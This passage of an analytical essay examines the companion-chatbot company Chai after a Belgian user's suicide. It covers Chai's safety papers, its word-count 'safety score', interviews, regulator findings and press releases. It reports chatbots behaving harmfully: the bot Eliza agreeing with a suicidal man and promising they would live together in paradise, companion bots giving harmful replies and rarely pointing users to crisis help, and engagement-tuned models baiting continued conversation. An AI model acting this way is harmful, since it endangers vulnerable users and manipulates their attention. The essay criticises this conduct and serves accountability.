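*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested how 25 chatbots responded to teenagers' emergencies, including suicidal thoughts. Two paediatricians who did not know which chatbot had written each response judged 22 per cent of the companion bots' responses appropriate, against 83 per cent for general assistants.

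In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) simulated 960 conversations with people who were considering or planning suicide. They tested Character.AI and Replika but not Chai. An AI judge counted an average of 15.1 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation for the companion apps and 5.0 for the general models. The rate of referral to crisis help was 5.4 per cent for the companion apps and 82.9 per cent for the general models. Liao and colleagues caution that their data can't separate the effects of training, instructions and product design, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of engagement tuning.

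One of their results is relevant to Chai's crisis message. Grok 4.3, a general chatbot, recognised the crisis in 85 per cent of its conversations, yet 82.5 per cent of them contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour. Detecting that a user is in danger helps only if the software also changes its reply.

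## What Beauchamp and Chai said about safety afterwards

Within weeks of telling Vice about a helpline text beneath the bot's replies, Beauchamp published a paper with Rialan and others about changing the replies themselves. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk et al., 2023) tests whether a safer chatbot drives users away. It appeared in April and reports how many users came back after thirty days, so those users must have joined by the end of March. Chai had probably planned the test before La Libre published Pierre's story.

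### Moderation and retention

The researchers gave each new user one of five versions of the chatbot, all based on the GPT-J model fine-tuned on novels. Chai lets people rewrite replies they don't like, and three of the versions were trained further on these edits. One was trained only on edits that had passed a safety filter, and another on all of them. The third was the same model as the second, with a moderation layer to reject unsafe responses.

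To score safety, they ran 10,000 replies from each version through toxic-bert, a public classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be unsafe:

safety = 1 − average threat score

| Version | Safety score | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| Novels only | 50.5% | baseline |
| Plus safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Plus filtered user edits | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Plus all user edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
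| All user edits, with moderation layer | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Among the first three versions, the safer ones had higher retention, but they had also had more training, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. The fairer comparison is between filtered and unfiltered edits, where about 5.5 per cent fewer users came back with the filter (1.206 ÷ 1.276). With the moderation layer added to the unfiltered model, about 5.4 per cent more came back. The paper gives no group sizes or error margins, so either difference could be noise.

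Still, Chai could apparently reject some unsafe replies without losing many users, which removes one commercial excuse for not doing so.

The definition of unsafe is a bigger problem. Chai filtered the edits with OpenAI's moderation tool, and the categories listed in the paper cover hate, sex and violence but not self-harm. The omission may be a mistake, because self-harm is among the same tool's categories in a second Chai paper from two months later. If it isn't, an edit that gently encouraged suicide could have gone into the training data as safe. The researchers also don't specify what the moderation layer rejected. They write that it rejects "user responses" but presumably mean the bot's responses, since the bot's safety score went up.

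That layer also makes the March statements look less substantial. When Beauchamp told Vice about a notice under the conversation, some of Chai's new users were probably already talking to a version that could discard a bad reply. The paper mentions neither the notice nor the Belgian death. Its example of what moderation can spoil is a user who wants the bot to impersonate a famous character.

### A safety score that counts words

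In June 2023 Beauchamp co-wrote a broader policy statement, *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023), which named three principles. "Content safeguarding" means replies should pose no risk to users. "Stability and robustness" means the system should behave predictably in unfamiliar situations and under deliberate attack. "Operational transparency and traceability" means the company should be able to inspect what its bots have done.

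The most concrete safeguard is a test of new personas before they go public. Chai feeds each one thousands of logged conversations, runs a classifier over its replies and discards it if too many look unsafe. This partly addresses De Ketelaere's complaint that companies released chatbots without testing them. The test might have stopped a persona like De Standaard's Shirley, provided the logged conversations included suicidal users and the classifier could recognise replies that encouraged suicide. It seems much less likely to catch a bot that becomes dangerous by agreeing with one man for six weeks. The paper doesn't give the number of personas that failed.

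To make its model robust, Chai retrained it often on recent conversations and used people's ratings to bring it closer to their preferences. This is a reasonable way to build a popular product, but following a user's preferences is dangerous when he wants the bot to agree that he should die.

The third principle bears on Pierre's case. Lu and colleagues wrote that Chai logs every conversation on a private server and can retrieve the full exchange when a user flags a reply. If Chai already did this in early 2023, which seems likely given how many conversations it had used for training, it could have looked up what Eliza wrote to Pierre once it knew which account was his. Flagging would not have helped while he was alive, because a man who believes that a bot loves him has no reason to report it.

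To show that the framework worked, they measured the share of words in each day's conversations that appear on a list of "not safe for work" words. The list covers hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence:

s̄ = (1/N) Σ 1(wₙ ∈ V)

N is the number of words that day and V is the list. Each word wₙ counts as 1 if it is on the list and 0 if it isn't. The paper calls the result a "safety score", although a lower score means a safer platform.

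The formula is easy to try on single replies. Chai did not publish the list, so the second line below assumes it includes "kill" and "suicide".

| Reply | Words | Listed words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| We will live together, as one person, in paradise. (Eliza, to Pierre) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Please don't kill yourself. Call a suicide helpline. (invented) | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |

By this measure, Eliza's promise is perfectly safe and the attempt to save someone's life is unsafe. A bot could improve its score by avoiding the subject of suicide with people who need to talk about it.

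The daily average also hides rare, extreme conversations. The paper gives typical traffic as 2 million conversations a day of about 500 words each, or a billion words. A 5,000-word conversation made up entirely of words on the list would raise the day's score by 0.000005.

A word count can still track how much crude or explicit language a platform has, and the researchers reported clear falls after updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023. They didn't break the falls down by category, so less talk about sex could account for most of the improvement. The last update came in the month when Chai added its crisis message, but they don't describe what the update contained. They concluded from these falls that "our model is safe to be deployed in real-world settings", which the evidence doesn't come close to supporting.

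The June paper does not mention Pierre's death or the crisis message either. In March Rialan had said that Chai's own efforts made the model emotional and engaging, but the paper introduces the danger as coming from users who, "intentionally or unintentionally", design chatbots that fall short of safety standards. Some users surely do, though Chai presumably made the default Eliza itself.

### Beauchamp on friendship and attention

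By January 2025 Chai had 1.4 million daily users, and Beauchamp talked about them at length in *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, an episode of Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers. He recalled that his first bots, which offered news and recipes, attracted nobody. The day after his sister built a therapist bot, the app had 20 active users, who spent an average of 20 minutes on it, and he realised what people wanted.

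Chai's chief executive therefore knew from the company's earliest days that people would talk to its bots about their troubles, which makes the lack of any suicide warning in early 2023 harder to excuse.

Beauchamp said people like talking to an AI because it doesn't judge them, is available at 3am and compliments them more readily than a person does. He argued that people feel they have wasted their time after using TikTok, whereas with an AI "you feel like you actually have a friend". He said users with depression or eating disorders had told the company that the AI helped them, and he thought there was "something intrinsically healthy" about the interaction.

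Some of those users are probably right about their own lives. But Chai hears mostly from people who are well enough to write in and like the app enough to do so. Pierre might have praised Eliza in his fifth week. And although the feeling of having wasted an evening is unpleasant, it is one of the things that gets people to put the phone down.

Beauchamp said a typical session lasted 90 minutes and included about 150 messages. If that is right, spending hours with a bot is not unusual on Chai, and the company would need some other way to notice a user like Pierre.

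He also said that Chai used to wait thirty days to see how many users a new model kept, but now had 5,000 users rate each model, which gave a result in about three hours. With five AI researchers, the company could test at least 100 models a week. The change makes sense for entertainment, but a three-hour test cannot detect harm that builds up over six weeks. Even the old thirty-day test was shorter than Pierre's time with Eliza.

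Beauchamp made a remark to Latent Space that looks worse in hindsight. He said he had passed over cryptocurrency because he expected trouble, and preferred "something that governments wouldn't have a problem with".

He does not bring up the Belgian case in the first half of the interview, which covers the company's history and its users' psychology. The published chapter titles for the second half are about models, evaluation, costs and hiring.

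Beauchamp discussed ethics and safety on a second podcast, in a chapter of MLST's *Blurring Reality* (2025). Chai paid for the episode to attract engineers. According to a published summary, he compared AI companionship to children playing with dolls and argued that shutting down difficult conversations does more harm than allowing them within guardrails.

His second argument is serious, because a person who finally mentions suicide and gets a refusal may feel rejected and stop talking about it altogether. But the complaint about Eliza was that it agreed with Pierre, not that it kept talking to him, so the argument's strength depends on what the guardrails are.

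The doll comparison is weaker. A child supplies both sides of the conversation with a doll, and nobody has trained the doll to keep the child playing. The same summary describes a model that began ending every message with a question after being trained for engagement, because people find questions hard to leave unanswered.

The hosts said they had pushed for more discussion of the "potential negatives" and that "some of it got edited out". The episode therefore gives a fair idea of the case Beauchamp wanted to make, but it doesn't reliably show what the hosts asked him.

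### Questions from the Senate and from Australia

Between the two podcasts, on 2 April 2025, the US senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch wrote to Beauchamp about the risks that companion apps pose to young people. In the letter, released by the Office of Senator Padilla (2025), they asked him four things:

1. Which safety measures had Chai introduced, when, and with what evidence that they worked?
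2. What data did it train its models on, and how did that affect the chance of users meeting sensitive or age-inappropriate themes?
3. Who made the decisions about safety, how many people worked on it, and when had the company hired them?
4. How did it protect the wellbeing of staff who had to deal with disturbing material?

A full answer to the first question would establish when the crisis message went live and how often it appeared. The senators also wrote that "at least two individuals" had died by suicide since 2023 after extensive conversations with AI chatbots. They mentioned a 14-year-old boy but named nobody. Pierre's death also fits their description, though they may have meant a different case.

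Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, had the power to demand answers, and it asked about many of the same issues. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in 2026, summarises what Chai and three other companies reported for July to September 2025. When Chai detected self-harm in a user's message, it did not direct that user to help, a finding that bears directly on Beauchamp's promise to Vice.

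This is surprising, because the 2023 crisis message was meant solely to direct users to help. But according to the regulator's summary, Chai also told eSafety that when its classifiers flagged an intention to self-harm, a different model took over and provided "resources and de-escalation". The most likely explanation is timing, since Chai said it was "rolling out" a system to refuse and redirect such messages, and the regulator lists real-time redirection among the changes made after it sent its notice in October.

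That doesn't explain what happened to the original message. If the helpline notice had been running since 2023, Chai would have had every reason to mention it to eSafety. Either Chai had dropped the notice by the summer of 2025, or it still had the notice but didn't get credit for it. The first seems more likely to me, but eSafety relied on the companies' answers and did no testing of its own.

Chai's other answers describe progress. The company reported using a reward model on all the models it hosted itself to prevent replies that could contain self-harm material. In 2023, its published reward models had scored replies only for engagement. Chai also said it attacked its own models before each release to look for failures (red-teaming) and retrained its classifiers on what it found.

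Chai counted only 6.5 people responsible for trust and safety, including engineers who spent up to 40 per cent of their time on it. With 1.4 million daily users that January, Chai had more than 200,000 users for each of them. Over the three months, it confirmed 28 user reports about self-harm worldwide, compared with 642 at its larger competitor Character.AI. With so many users, the low count far more plausibly reflects how rarely people file reports than how rarely self-harm came up.

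### The "safest version"

In a press release of 21 February 2026, CHAI (2026) announced a classifier that scans conversations for suicidal thoughts as they happen. The company wrote that its AI should respond with compassion and point people towards helplines, professionals, friends or family. This goes further than the 2023 notice because it covers the bot's own replies.

The rest of the release is less convincing. Chai claimed to take "all necessary safety measures to ensure our users do not self-harm", but no company can guarantee that outcome. It called its AI a "compassionate lifeline", then said in the next paragraph that it was no substitute for professional care. It also claimed to follow the guidelines of the International Association for Suicide Prevention, but reported no test of how its bots respond. It referred readers to the June 2023 framework for its methods, though the only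 measurement in that paper is the word count. The release also reused a sentence from the paper's abstract about the framework's "successful implementation".

The following month CHAI (2026) announced age checks through Apple and Google. These may protect children, but Pierre was in his thirties.

Beauchamp spoke again on 12 July, in PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026). Chai issued the piece, which reads like an interview by an unnamed questioner who has had an "exclusive look" at the app. Beauchamp believed the latest version was the safest the company had ever released. He wanted a system that would "delight our customers" and protect their long-term wellbeing. He named two main difficulties, moderating what users create and making the models and algorithms safe, and the second at least places part of the problem within the company.

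As in 2023, Beauchamp offered speed and effort as evidence, saying that everyone was in the office from nine to nine on a Saturday and that a new "AI governance system" had shipped "in record time". By then Chai had more than $100 million a year in revenue and about 15 staff. Beauchamp gave no figures on how the new system handled a suicidal user, and neither he nor the company mentioned the Belgian death in the release.

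Chai issued the press release on the occasion of a review by Apple. It said the app was "currently in the Apple App Store Review Process" but didn't say why. Apple reviews every new app and update, so this could have been routine, although companies don't usually issue press releases about routine checks. PiunikaWeb's *Chai AI no longer available on Android and iOS* reported the app's disappearance from both Apple's and Google's stores in October 2023. The app later returned. No independent account seems to have established what prompted the 2026 review or how it ended.
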